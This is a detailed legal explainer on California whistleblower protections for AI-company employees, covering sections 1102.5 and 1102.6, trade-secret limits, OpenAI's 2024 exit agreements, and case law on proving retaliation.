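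However, a statute can turn any of these into a legal obligation. A company that falsely tells customers it follows a safety standard may be violating a consumer protection law, and the underlying law is then the ban on deception, not the standard. SB 53 now requires the largest frontier developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. An employee who sees her company break a promise should ask whether some law required it to keep the promise or to be truthful about it.

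### Violations that have not happened yet

People who work on safety often want to report a violation before it happens, but the wording of subdivision (b) leaves some doubt about whether it protects them if they do. It protects employees who report information that they reasonably believe "discloses a violation", which most naturally means one that is under way or complete. Subdivision (c), by contrast, protects refusals to join in an activity that "would result in" a violation. An employer could argue that the Legislature knew how to cover future violations and did so only for refusals.

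California's appellate courts do not seem to have settled whether section 1102.5 protects an employee who objects before a violation occurs. *Killgore* is the best support for employees. The consultant objected to the omission while his team was still preparing the environmental report, and the Ninth Circuit let his claim go to a jury even though nobody had yet published the incomplete version.

The statute's purpose also supports protecting employees who report a violation before it occurs. If the law protected an engineer only after her company had filed a false report, it would discourage her from speaking up before the filing, when her warning would be most useful. This argument seems strong if a manager has already ordered the violation or someone has begun to carry it out. It is much weaker if the employee only fears that the company will eventually break some law. She can reduce this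 doubt by reporting what people have already done, such as drafting the false statement, as well as what she expects them to do.

### Refusing to take part

*Nejadian* is the leading case on the stricter standard that subdivision (c) sets for refusals. Patrick Nejadian was a chief environmental health specialist for Los Angeles County, in a program that approved septic systems. After a wildfire destroyed homes in Tujunga Canyon, the county's board of supervisors asked the health department to help the owners rebuild. The department decided to let them keep their old septic systems without upgrading them to current standards. Nejadian thought this violated the plumbing code. He testified that his division's director told him to disregard some of the code's requirements and sign off on a contractor's requests, and that he refused.

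He later alleged that the county had retaliated, in part by ignoring his transfer requests. A jury awarded him almost $300,000, which the trial judge reduced by about $40,000.

The Court of Appeal reversed the rest, holding that under subdivision (c) an employee must prove that the activity he refused to join would actually have resulted in a violation. He must identify the specific activity and the specific law. The judge decides whether the activity would have violated that law, because that is a question of law. The jury then decides whether the employee refused to take part and whether the employer punished him for it. The Judicial Council of California has since added this rule to the directions for its standard jury instruction.

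Nejadian mostly referred to "the Code" in general terms, and his two specific examples both failed. In the first, he wanted the owner of a new spa in Altadena to show that the septic system could expand if necessary. The contractor said in emails that the spa would not affect the system, and Nejadian had no evidence that it would. In the second, a homeowner wanted to rebuild with his existing septic systems. The plumbing code allowed officials to grant only the minimum necessary exceptions for buildings destroyed by fire, and Nejadian did not show that the county went further.

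Nejadian might have done better under subdivision (b). He had also told his managers that their changes to the guidelines violated the county code, and under (b) he would have needed only a reasonable belief that this was true. But he added his section 1102.5 claim in the middle of the trial, and the judge let the jury consider it only under subdivision (c). Under (b), the county could still have argued that its lawyers had reviewed the policy and found it lawful, but a jury could have weighed that against Nejadian's long experience with septic systems.

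Refusal claims can succeed when the rule is specific enough. In the California Court of Appeal's *Nosal-Tabor v. Sharp Chula Vista Medical Center* (2015), a nurse had refused to perform cardiac stress tests because she believed the hospital's written procedures for nurses did not meet state requirements. According to the opinion, the hospital argued that it had fired her for refusing to carry out "her lawful job duties". The trial judge agreed and ended the case, but the appeals court revived her claim under subdivision (c). She could compare the hospital's procedures with the state's requirements and show what was missing, whereas the code Nejadian relied on was full of exceptions.

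Because the two subdivisions differ, an engineer who reasonably but mistakenly believes an order is unlawful is protected if she objects to it, but not if she refuses it. She is safer if she explains to her manager, preferably in writing, which facts make her think the order is illegal. The explanation may count as a report under subdivision (b) even if (c) does not protect her refusal. But it does not give her a right to disobey a lawful order, and the company may say it fired her only for disobeying.

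### One report, written two ways

Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that conversations that users had asked the company to delete are still in its training data. She drafts a short message to her manager:

> Deleted chats are still in the training set. We need to fix this.

She could expand it into a complaint about policy:

> I think we are far too careless with people's conversations. Users trust us, and training on chats they wanted gone is a terrible way to treat them. We should be much stricter about privacy.

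Or she could use it to disclose facts that point to a violation:

> On March 3, I found about 40,000 conversations in the training set that users had asked us to delete in January. Our records list those requests as complete. I believe this violates California's consumer privacy law, which gives people the right to have a company delete their personal information. Please investigate.

A company could describe the policy complaint as a disagreement about how careful to be. The other version gives dates, numbers and a conflict between the company's records and its data, so the manager can check it. Under *Ross*, the engineer did not have to mention privacy law, but doing so helps prove what she believed at the time. She may still be wrong, because the right to deletion has exceptions and one might apply. Under *Contreras*, a mistake would not end her claim if her reading of the law was reasonable.

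## Can a confidentiality agreement or trade secret stop a report?

Technology companies often require employees to sign broad nondisclosure agreements, and an AI company's agreement may cover almost everything an engineer sees at work. The engineer who found deleted conversations in the training data might well breach such an agreement by describing them to the state Attorney General. Subdivision (a) of section 1102.5 forbids her employer to use confidentiality rules to block a protected disclosure. But subdivision (g) makes an exception for trade secrets, and what that exception allows is much less clear.

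### Confidentiality rules

Subdivision (a) applies to any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations to the recipients the statute lists. It does not mention contracts, so an employer could argue that it doesn't cover a signed agreement. The law student Ben Gantt points out that SB 53 names contracts as well as policies, so that argument fails for the employees SB 53 covers. The argument also seems weak under section 1102.5, because an agreement that every new employee has to sign is effectively a company policy.

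The Institute for Law & AI observes that a nondisclosure agreement can deter a whistleblower even when a court might refuse to enforce it, and that very few people seriously consider quitting over their hiring paperwork. But subdivision (a) lets employees challenge a gag rule directly, as one Google employee did in 2016.

### *Doe v. Google*

The case began at Nest, a Google-owned company. *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that Google fired a Nest worker for posting complaints about management on Facebook, and said he had violated its guidelines on confidential data. Google reinstated him two months later. By then he had notified the state that he intended to sue as John Doe over the company's confidentiality rules. Two other workers later joined him, including one the staffing agency Adecco had placed at Google.

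They sued under the Private Attorneys General Act, or PAGA, which lets employees seek penalties on the state's behalf for violations of the Labor Code. The California Court of Appeal's *Doe v. Google, Inc* (2020) sorts their complaints about the rules into three groups. They alleged that the rules stopped employees from:

- using their skills and experience to compete with Google
- reporting violations of law to managers, private attorneys or the government
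- talking about their pay and working conditions, or even writing a novel about Silicon Valley

Google's rules included a clause preserving employees' right to tell government agencies about violations. The plaintiffs alleged that the clause was meaningless because in practice Google threatened employees for disclosing anything.

Google filed a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint fails as a matter of law even if its allegations are true. The trial judge agreed with Google that the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on unions and collective action by workers, displaced the state claims about confidentiality. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in September 2020, in a 2–1 vote according to JD Supra.

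The majority agreed that the federal act arguably covered some of the dispute, such as rules against discussing working conditions. But the act does not protect an employee who reports securities fraud or foreign bribery to the government, because those reports do not concern working conditions. It also mainly covers workers acting together, while the California laws protect employees individually. The California Court of Appeal said these laws set a minimum employment standard, "an employee anti-gag rule". The court saw little risk of interfering with the federal labor board, which had settled its own complaint against Google without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

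The decision is especially useful to senior AI staff. The labor board had left Doe's firing out of its complaint because he was a supervisor, and the federal act does not protect supervisors. Section 1102.5 has no such exclusion, so a researcher who manages a team can rely on it.

### What the trial judge made of Google's rules

The whistleblowing claims were less successful once the case returned to the trial court. The plaintiffs asked the judge to rule, without a trial, that several of Google's documents were unlawful on their face. In January 2022, the San Francisco Superior Court granted only part of that request in *Doe v. Google, Inc*.

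Google's employment agreement defined confidential information as "any information in any form" that related to Google or its business and was not generally known. The judge held that this definition was so broad that it worked as an unlawful ban on joining a competitor. But he did not find that the same agreement violated subdivision (a) on its face. Another section allowed employees to file complaints with government agencies and disclose relevant information to them. The agreement also incorporated a code of conduct that repeatedly directed employees to report suspected violations to a hotline, human resources or a manager.

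The plaintiffs also challenged a training course called "You Said What?!". One slide advised employees to avoid concluding in writing that Google was acting "illegally" or "negligently". In an exercise, a fictional employee feared that the company was rushing an unsafe stroller to market. The course recommended cutting the part of his email to his manager that predicted lawsuits and personal liability. The judge did not think this prevented whistleblowing, since the fictional employee still sent his warning. He contrasted the course with allegations by employees of the e-cigarette company Juul, who said the company had held drills to hide incriminating evidence from government inspectors. A federal judge had allowed their claim under section 1102.5 to proceed, including their challenge to a nondisclosure agreement.

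The ruling on the training course is hard to reconcile with subdivision (b), because a sentence saying that the company is breaking the law is some of the best evidence that the employee believed it. An engineer who follows Google's advice can still warn her manager, but she leaves that evidence out of her report.

The judge had ruled only that the plaintiffs could not win these claims without a trial, not that Google's rules were lawful. Google settled for $27 million before a trial took place. Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement* (2023) reports that a judge approved the deal on December 4, 2023, and awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $9 million. The state received 75 percent of the roughly $17.7 million left after fees and other deductions, and the rest went to 96,939 employees, who got between $20 and $79 each. Temporary workers and contractors got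 nothing from this settlement.

Google admitted no wrongdoing. In a court filing, the state's labor agency said the settlement had led Google to change its policies and had notified employees of their rights. The policy changes and the notice were probably worth more to most employees than the money. Under the 2022 ruling, a clearly worded exception for reports to agencies makes even a very broad confidentiality agreement much harder to challenge under subdivision (a).

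### *Cassel v. Google*

PAGA penalties punish an employer for a gag rule, but an employee might prefer a court order that stops the employer from using it. DeWayne Cassel, who sued Google in 2017 over its confidentiality policies and its treatment of him, asked for an injunction while his case was pending. The trial judge ruled against him, and Lawzilla's *DeWayne Cassel v. Google LLC* reproduces the ruling.

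The ruling left open whether a court would block a confidentiality policy under subdivision (a), because Cassel had not asked the judge to suspend any policy. He wanted Google to place him in a different job and not retaliate against him. The judge found that he had not shown that his complaints had probably caused the treatment he objected to. A general order against retaliation would also have been too vague, since it would only have told Google to obey the law. But the judge rejected Google's attempt to narrow the lawsuit and allowed Cassel to keep seeking penalties and an injunction over the harm the policies did to other employees.

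### The trade secret exception

Subdivision (g) is a single sentence, and most of it concerns lawyers and doctors. The words that matter for trade secrets, which FindLaw reproduces in full, do the following:

- **"This section does not apply"** removes the protection of all of section 1102.5, not just subdivision (a).
- **"rules, regulations, or policies that implement"** the confidentiality of trade secret information allows a company to have rules that keep its trade secrets confidential.
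- **"actions by employers against employees who violate"** that confidentiality allows the company to discipline or fire someone for a breach.
- **"trade secret information"** has no definition in the section. For the privileges of lawyers' clients and doctors' patients, by contrast, subdivision (g) refers to particular articles of the Evidence Code.

The Institute for Law & AI defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because it is secret and that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Much of an AI company's internal work could meet that definition.

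On the broadest reading, an employee loses all protection under section 1102.5 if her report contains a trade secret, even if she sends it only to a regulator. The California Public Utilities Commission takes roughly this position in its guidance for whistleblowers in the industries it regulates, which says that state law does not protect private employees' disclosures "that reveal a trade secret". This is one agency's guidance, not a court's interpretation.

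A narrower reading seems better. The exception covers employees who "violate" confidentiality, and an engineer does not obviously do that by showing a document to a manager who is entitled to see it. She could argue the same about a confidential report to an agency that will keep the document secret, though this is less certain. The exception also covers only policies that implement the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a rule that treats every internal document as secret goes well beyond that. If a company could defeat any report by pointing to a trade secret somewhere in it, subdivision (a) would do little for employees in the industries where secrecy is most common. Courts also read the Labor Code liberally in employees' favor, as *Kolla's* noted, which supports the narrower reading, but an employee cannot count on a court adopting it.

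### Evaluations, weights and training data

How much the exception matters depends on what an employee needs to show. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are probably the clearest trade secrets an AI company has. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, companies could obtain a rival's weights by hiring an employee with access to them. Whistleblowers should rarely need to disclose weights, because they alone reveal little about whether anyone broke the law. An employee who copied the weights would also give her employer a strong reason to fire her.

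An unreleased evaluation is a harder case. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model could not help anyone make a dangerous pathogen, but an internal evaluation shows that it could. The evaluation is the best evidence that the statement was false. It may also describe testing methods and capabilities that competitors would like to know about, so the company could plausibly call it a trade secret.

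The employee could limit her risk by reporting only that the test took place, when it was done, who has the results, and that they contradict what the company told the regulator. The regulator could then demand the document. The company would have more trouble claiming trade secret protection for the fact that it made a false statement than for the document.

The same approach works for training data. A company's choice of sources and how it filters them may be valuable secrets, but a competitor would learn very little from the fact that a dataset still contains conversations users asked to delete. Sending an agency the conversations themselves could expose the users' private information, so a description or a few redacted examples would be safer.

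### The federal immunity

A federal law gives employees some protection when a description is not enough. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has provided immunity for certain confidential disclosures, which the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* sets out in section 1833(b). Nobody can hold a person civilly or criminally liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret if she does so:

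- in confidence
- to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney
- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law

The immunity also covers trade secrets in a court filing made under seal. An employee who sues for retaliation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under similar restrictions. Unlike section 1102.5, the act covers contractors and consultants and protects a disclosure to a lawyer who does not work for the company.

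Any agreement with an employee or contractor about confidential information must include notice of the immunity or refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that doesn't comply cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees from that person under the act. The immunity applies even without the notice.

The immunity has limits. The word "solely" could cause trouble for someone who also wanted to embarrass her employer or help a competitor. The immunity does not excuse obtaining files unlawfully, such as by breaking into a system she has no right to use. It also covers only liability under trade secret law, so it does not stop the company from firing her, nor does it expressly bar a breach of contract claim.

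She would therefore still need section 1102.5 to protect her job, but subdivision (g) may deny her that protection. She could argue that a disclosure that federal law expressly permits does not "violate" the confidentiality of a trade secret. That seems a good argument, but the federal act does not define the California exception.

Like section 1102.5, the immunity depends on a suspected violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI therefore concludes that AI whistleblowers can disclose trade secrets only to report violations, and only in confidence to the government, perhaps through a lawyer. If an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law, neither statute protects an employee who sends the evaluation to an agency.

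### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox published the terms that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to accept. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all of their vested equity, meaning shares or similar interests they already earned. Gantt puts the amount at about $1.7 million for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who spoke out anyway. Gizmodo reports that some people had only a week to decide.

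Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology. Gizmodo noted that Altman's signature reportedly appeared on some documents containing such provisions. On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released them from the ban on criticism, unless the ban bound both sides, and promised to remove the language from future exit paperwork.

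More allegations followed in July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* summarizes a letter in which whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements could penalize employees for raising concerns with federal regulators. They also said the agreements made employees waive their right to federal whistleblower awards.

Subdivision (a) would have reached only some of these terms:

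| Term | Would subdivision (a) have reached it? |
|---|---|
| Penalties for raising concerns with regulators | Yes, if the employee reasonably suspected a violation of law |
| Lifelong ban on criticism | Only so far as it prevented protected disclosures, not for criticism in public |
| Secrecy about the agreement itself | Only if it stopped someone from showing an agency an agreement she believed was unlawful |
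| Loss of vested equity | Only as a penalty for a protected disclosure |
| Giving up federal awards | Probably not, because subdivision (a) concerns the freedom to report, not payment for it |

Subdivision (a) would therefore not have helped an ex-employee who wanted to tell a newspaper that OpenAI was careless about safety, even though the agreements became notorious for suppressing that kind of speech. It might not have helped her report to an agency either, because it protects "an employee" and she had left. The SEC's rule avoids that problem by forbidding anyone to impede an "individual" from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

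Cassel also relied on another California law, which might have protected some public criticism. Since 2019, it has restricted nondisparagement agreements that deny employees the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, such as sexual harassment. It would have been little use to someone complaining about the safety of a model.

### Developers' policies since 2024

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute. In a November 2025 survey, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but had not made them public. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December that Anthropic was about to publish its policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so.

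OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (revised January 2026) covers concerns about workplace conduct, business practices, and "the safety or societal impact of OpenAI's technology". It prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and provides ways to do so anonymously. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, campaigns for companies to publish such policies and had given OpenAI detailed criticism of the earlier version, so it is well placed to compare the two but has some stake in the result.

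Unlike section 1102.5, OpenAI's policy on paper protects an employee who raises a safety concern even if she does not think anyone has broken the law. But she could not sue under section 1102.5 just because OpenAI broke that promise, since a company policy is not a statute or regulation. The published policy also does not show what her own confidentiality agreement contains, so she would still need to check whether the agreement has an exception for reports to government agencies and whether any of her equity depends on her silence.

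## How is retaliation proved?

An employee who made a protected report must also connect it to what her employer did to her. Few managers put a retaliatory motive in writing, and a company can usually point to another reason for a dismissal, such as missed deadlines or a reorganization. The outcome therefore often depends on which side has to prove its explanation, and how convincingly. The Legislature set those rules in 2003, in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, but some courts kept using an older test that was harder on employees. On January 27, 2022, the California Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* that courts must apply section 1102.6 instead.

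### Lawson and the mistinted paint

Wallen Lawson worked for the paint manufacturer PPG from 2015 to 2017, looking after its products in Lowe's home improvement stores in Southern California. According to Kruger, who wrote the court's opinion, PPG judged him on his sales and on "market walks", in which managers followed him around a store and scored how he dealt with staff and customers. He got the highest rating on his first walk. His supervisor, Clarence Moore, attended all the later ones, and the scores soon fell sharply. Lawson also missed many monthly sales targets, and in spring 2017 PPG put him on a performance improvement plan.

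Lawson said Moore began ordering him that same spring to mistint slow-selling paint, meaning to tint it a shade no customer had requested. Lowe's would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy back the unsold stock. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline and told Moore he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but Moore kept supervising and evaluating Lawson. Some months later, PPG concluded that Lawson had not met the goals in his plan. Moore and his own supervisor recommended firing Lawson, and PPG did.

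Both sides had a plausible explanation for Lawson's dismissal. He had missed his targets, but the man he had reported helped score his work and recommended firing him.

### The *McDonnell Douglas* test

Lawson sued in federal court, where the trial judge applied a test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 US Supreme Court decision about job discrimination. California courts had borrowed it for whistleblower cases because section 1102.5 originally came with no rules of proof. It applies when the employee has only circumstantial evidence of the employer's motive, and it has three steps:

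1. The employee shows that she made a protected report, that the employer then acted against her, and that there was a causal link between the two.
2. The employer offers evidence of a legitimate reason for what it did.
3. The employee proves that this reason was a pretext, meaning a false explanation that covers up retaliation.

The judge found that Lawson had made an initial case of retaliation. PPG then cited his market walks and his lack of progress under the plan as its reasons for firing him. The judge decided that Lawson did not have enough evidence that these reasons were a pretext, and ruled for PPG without a trial.

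On appeal, Lawson argued that the judge should have used section 1102.6, which does not mention pretext. The Ninth Circuit thought his appeal depended on which test applied. California's appeals courts had been inconsistent on this, so the Ninth Circuit asked the state's Supreme Court to decide.

### The two steps of section 1102.6

Section 1102.6 gives each side something to prove:

- **The employee** must prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her protected conduct was a contributing factor in the employer's action. A contributing factor is any factor that, alone or with others, tended to affect the decision.
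- **The employer** must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing even without the report, and that its reasons were legitimate and had nothing to do with the report. Lawyers call this the same-decision defense. Clear and convincing evidence makes a fact highly probable.

Kruger held for a unanimous court that these steps replace *McDonnell Douglas* in section 1102.5 cases. Courts use the older test to decide whether an employer acted for its stated reason or to retaliate, which assumes it had only one reason. But under section 1102.6, an employee meets her burden if retaliation was one of the employer's reasons, even if the stated reason was also genuine. Requiring her to prove pretext would make her disprove a stated reason that may well be true.

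PPG argued that courts should keep using *McDonnell Douglas* to decide whether the employer had a retaliatory motive, since an employee must still prove one. Kruger agreed that the employee must prove motive but rejected the test, because motive can be proved in other ways and a test for finding a single true reason fits badly with a statute that allows for several. Most federal courts had reached the same conclusion about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law whose whistleblower provisions divide the burdens of proof in nearly the same way.

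In its brief, PPG Architectural Finishes (2021) also cited the legislative history to argue that legislators had wanted to make the employer's defense harder to prove, not to make the employee's case easier. Kruger accepted that much of the history concerned the employer's side. But PPG's main evidence was a Senate analysis that cited *McDonnell Douglas* while describing a quite different test, so the analysis did not show whether legislators meant to keep the actual *McDonnell Douglas* test. The court followed the text of section 1102.6, which covers both sides' burdens.

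PPG argued in the alternative that courts should use *McDonnell Douglas* only at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. Kruger rejected this because some employees with good cases would never reach a jury. An employee who could prove at trial that her report was one factor would first have to show that it was, in effect, the only factor. PPG warned that meritless claims would go to trial. Kruger replied that employers can also raise the same-decision defense at summary judgment, and that companies should complain to the Legislature if they think the employee's burden is too light.

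The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Standards for Whistleblower Claims* (2022) calls the section 1102.6 standard "arguably more employee-favorable". The employee's own burden is plainly lighter, so "arguably" seems unnecessary on that point. But applying this standard does not guarantee her a trial. Horvitz & Levy, an appellate law firm, reports that in a later case against the Regents of the University of California, an appeals court revived a doctor's claims because the trial judge had required proof of pretext. The court also said that the Regents could ask for summary judgment again under *Lawson*. It kept *McDonnell Douglas* for the doctor's claim under a separate health care whistleblower law, so an employee who sues under several statutes may have to meet different tests in the same case.

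### One dismissal under both tests

Suppose a safety engineer at an AI company makes a protected report to her director that the company has filed false test results with a state agency. Two weeks later, the director gives her a poor review, citing two deadlines that she did miss. The company fires her 40 days after the report. In her lawsuit, she obtains a message in which the director complained to a colleague that the engineer had been "a liability ever since she went after the filing".

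Under *McDonnell Douglas*, the report, the dismissal and the short gap between them are probably enough to establish her initial case. The company then produces the review, and she must prove that the missed deadlines were a pretext. The director's message helps her, but she did miss the deadlines, so a judge could decide that she has not shown the company's explanation to be false.

Under section 1102.6, she has to persuade a jury only that the report probably played some part in the decision. The message and the timing should do that. The company then has to show what it would have done if she had never made the report. Suppose it has dismissed some engineers for missing deadlines but kept others, and the jurors think there is a 60 percent chance that it would have dismissed her anyway:

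| Chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway | Meets a preponderance standard? | Meets a clear and convincing standard? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | No |
| 60% | Yes | No |
| 95% | Yes | Yes |

The engineer wins if the company's explanation is only 60 percent likely to be true. The law does not set a percentage for "highly probable", but 60 percent is too low. California's employment discrimination law also has a same-decision defense, but the employer only has to prove it by a preponderance of the evidence. If she had sued for discrimination, the company could establish that defense with the same 60 percent likelihood.

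The jurors could find, without contradiction, both that the report influenced the director and that the employee would probably have lost her job anyway. Under section 1102.6, she gets the benefit of the remaining doubt.

She also has to show that the people behind the decision knew about her report. A 2018 article in the legal magazine Advocate quotes a 2000 appeals decision that called evidence of the employer's awareness "essential". Anonymous hotlines make this harder to show, since a company can say it did not know who had complained. Lawson avoided the problem by also confronting Moore. Because section 1102.5 now covers employees whom the employer suspects of reporting, an anonymous reporter could instead prove that her manager had guessed it was her.

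### The 90-day presumption

The 90-day presumption of retaliation, in force since January 2024, appears in section 98.6 and in California's equal pay law, section 1197.5, but not in section 1102.5. Summaries are often unclear about this. For example, Rosenthal (2023) wrote in *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* that the legislature amended all three sections to create the presumption.

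A whistleblower can probably still use the presumption through section 98.6, which Liebert Cassidy Whitmore reads as also covering certain whistleblowing under section 1102.5. The engineer dismissed after 40 days should therefore bring claims under both sections. The text does not specify whether the presumption can also establish a contributing factor under section 1102.6.

The wording is also circular. The presumption applies if an employer takes "any action prohibited by this section" within 90 days, but section 98.6 prohibits a dismissal only if it was retaliatory, which is what the employee wants the court to presume. The sensible reading is that any dismissal, demotion or similar action within the 90 days triggers the presumption.

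The presumption may help employees less than it first appears to. The California Legislature's staff analysis of the bill says an employee would have to show only that the employer knew of her protected conduct and acted against her within the period. The employer could then offer evidence of a legitimate reason, and the employee would have to prove that this reason was a pretext. The analysis gives the example of a worker whose employer catches him stealing the day after he exercises his equal pay rights. The presumption would cover him, but proof of the theft would easily rebut it.

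On that reading, the presumption only makes the first step of *McDonnell Douglas* easier, and the engineer's 40-day gap had already made that step fairly easy. The bill's author described a stronger rule, under which the employer would have to prove that its reason was legitimate. The text makes the presumption "rebuttable" without specifying how much evidence is needed to rebut it. Section 1102.6 is clearer and places a heavier burden on the employer, so it is probably more valuable than the presumption to most whistleblowers. The presumption matters most to someone who has little evidence besides the timing.

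The author wanted the change partly because the Labor Commissioner had dismissed just over 90 percent of retaliation complaints, according to the state's most recent report. The author blamed this largely on the burden of proof, since workers rarely have access to the employer's reasons for acting. A coalition of employers that included the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts already considered timing, and that 90 days can mean little if, for example, the employee received a raise or a promotion in between. The objection has some merit, but the employer can use the raise or promotion to rebut the presumption.

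If the company waits until day 91 to act, the employee loses the presumption. She can still prove that her report contributed to the decision, because section 1102.6 has no such time limit.

### How employers still win

The same-decision defense is hard to establish, but employers do establish it, sometimes without a trial. In the California Court of Appeal's *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), the employee's own emails were the main evidence against her. Cynthia Vatalaro had been promoted, subject to six months' probation. She complained repeatedly that her new supervisor, Mindy Yamasaki, was giving her work below her job classification. Yamasaki then recommended ending Vatalaro's probation, calling her "insubordinate, disrespectful, and dishonest", and the county told her she would return to her old position.

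The county had argued only that it had a legitimate reason for its decision. The court said this was not enough, since an employer could then win by finding one good reason for a decision it had made mainly for bad ones. But the court concluded that the undisputed evidence met the higher standard. Vatalaro had declined a meeting by email, writing that she wanted to make valuable use of her time. She had told Yamasaki in another email that a clearer instruction an hour earlier would have saved a lot of time. She had sent a third with the subject line "Dear Fran", apparently a reference to a former county employee with a poor reputation as a manager. She did not dispute calling several work meetings a waste of time. The court accepted that she was generally competent, but the county had not dismissed her for the quality of her work.

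The decision is a little troubling because much of this behavior grew out of the dispute about her assignments. Vatalaro argued that the county had really punished her for continuing to complain. The court disagreed because Yamasaki had listed specific incidents that went beyond the complaints. It did not resolve whether the complaints were protected, so they may also have been weak evidence of retaliation.

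Donald Ververka, who ran a state home for veterans in Yountville, made more serious complaints. He reported broken elevators, a lack of heating and air-conditioning, and what he believed were violations of federal law. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024), he repeated many of these concerns to the head of the department in May 2017. A few days later, the department's undersecretary recommended removing him, and the next day the governor's office told him he was being removed.

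The undersecretary gave other reasons for the recommendation, saying that Ververka had signed expensive emergency repair contracts because he had not planned ahead, had come unprepared to meetings about a major project, and had been slow to replace lost documents that the home needed for federal funding. The jury found that some of Ververka's reports were protected and had contributed to the recommendation. But it found that the department had met its heavier burden and would have recommended his removal at that time even if he had reported nothing. The short gap between his complaints and his removal helped him show that his reports contributed to the recommendation, but it did not defeat the department's defense.

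Ververka then asked for a court declaration that the department had broken the law, and for his attorney's fees. An employee can get both in a discrimination case even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway, because the California Supreme Court treats that as only a partial defense. The California Court of Appeal held that under section 1102.6 it is a complete defense, which leaves the employee with nothing. The section makes no exception for any kind of relief. The judges also noted that a discrimination plaintiff must show that bias was a substantial factor, while a whistleblower need only show that the report was a contributing factor. They feared that without a complete defense, an employer could be liable over a few stray remarks.

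This reading of the text is reasonable, but it removes part of the benefit employees gained from *Lawson*, because an employer may owe nothing even when a jury finds that retaliation influenced a dismissal.

In *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (2025), a sheriff's deputy lost $400,000 in attorney's fees this way. D'Andre Lampkin had reported a confrontation with a retired deputy. He alleged that the retired deputy's friends then arranged Lampkin's suspension and a search of his home. The jury found that his protected conduct was a factor in the department's actions, but that the department would have taken them anyway. The trial judge awarded him fees because he had proved his part of the case. The California Court of Appeal reversed the award because an employee who obtains no relief has not brought a "successful action".

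In *Han v. Pfizer*, a federal case in Northern California, Pfizer won summary judgment by relying on its old performance reviews. Proskauer's *California Federal Court Grants Employer Summary Judgment Despite Protected Whistleblowing* describes the plaintiff as a compliance analytics employee who reported suspected illegal activity inside the company. He later raised the same concerns while disputing a notice that he was underperforming, and the company eventually dismissed him. Pfizer argued that finding compliance risks was just his job. According to the National Law Review, the judge rejected that argument and accepted for purposes of the motion that the reports were protected.

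Pfizer still won without a trial. Proskauer, which advises employers, writes that the company had documented his shortcomings for years before he reported anything. He had received the same criticism in several evaluations, and other evidence supported it. The judge therefore did not have to rely on criticism that managers wrote after they had a reason to want him gone.

### Performance dismissals and reorganizations at AI companies

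AI companies now face retaliation claims too, including from people dismissed by xAI and Figure AI. An AI company that says it dismissed a whistleblower for poor performance will want evidence like Pfizer's. The company in the engineer's case doesn't have it, because her only bad review came two weeks after her report, from the director who had called her a liability. A good review from shortly before the report would weaken the company's position further, as would evidence that it kept other engineers who had missed as many deadlines as she had.

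It also matters who wrote the reviews. Employment lawyers tell companies to keep records, and *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* (Borkenheim 2025) recommends documenting the reasons for any action that an employee might see as adverse, especially if she could bring a whistleblower claim. That is sensible for an honest employer, but a manager who wants to retaliate can do it too. Lawson's case shows why this matters, since Moore helped produce the market walk scores that PPG later relied on. Criticism from several people, or from someone who did not know about the report, is harder to dismiss as retaliation.

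A young company that has grown quickly may have few written performance reviews. This hurts the company more than the employee, because the company has to prove the same-decision defense.

Safety staff whose jobs involve arguing with management have reason to be careful about their tone. A researcher who emails her manager that launch reviews are a waste of time is creating the kind of evidence that decided *Vatalaro*. But if the company calls her "disruptive" and the only disruption was her protected report, she can answer that section 1102.6 requires the employer's reasons to be independent of the report, and annoyance at it is not.

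When a whistleblower loses her job in a reorganization, the company has to justify her dismissal, not just the layoffs as a whole. It can prove that it cut 200 jobs for sound financial reasons without explaining why hers was one of them. A layoff list from before her report that already included her position would be strong evidence for the company. If the director she had reported used discretion to pick the names afterward, the company would struggle to show that it was highly probable she would have been dismissed anyway.

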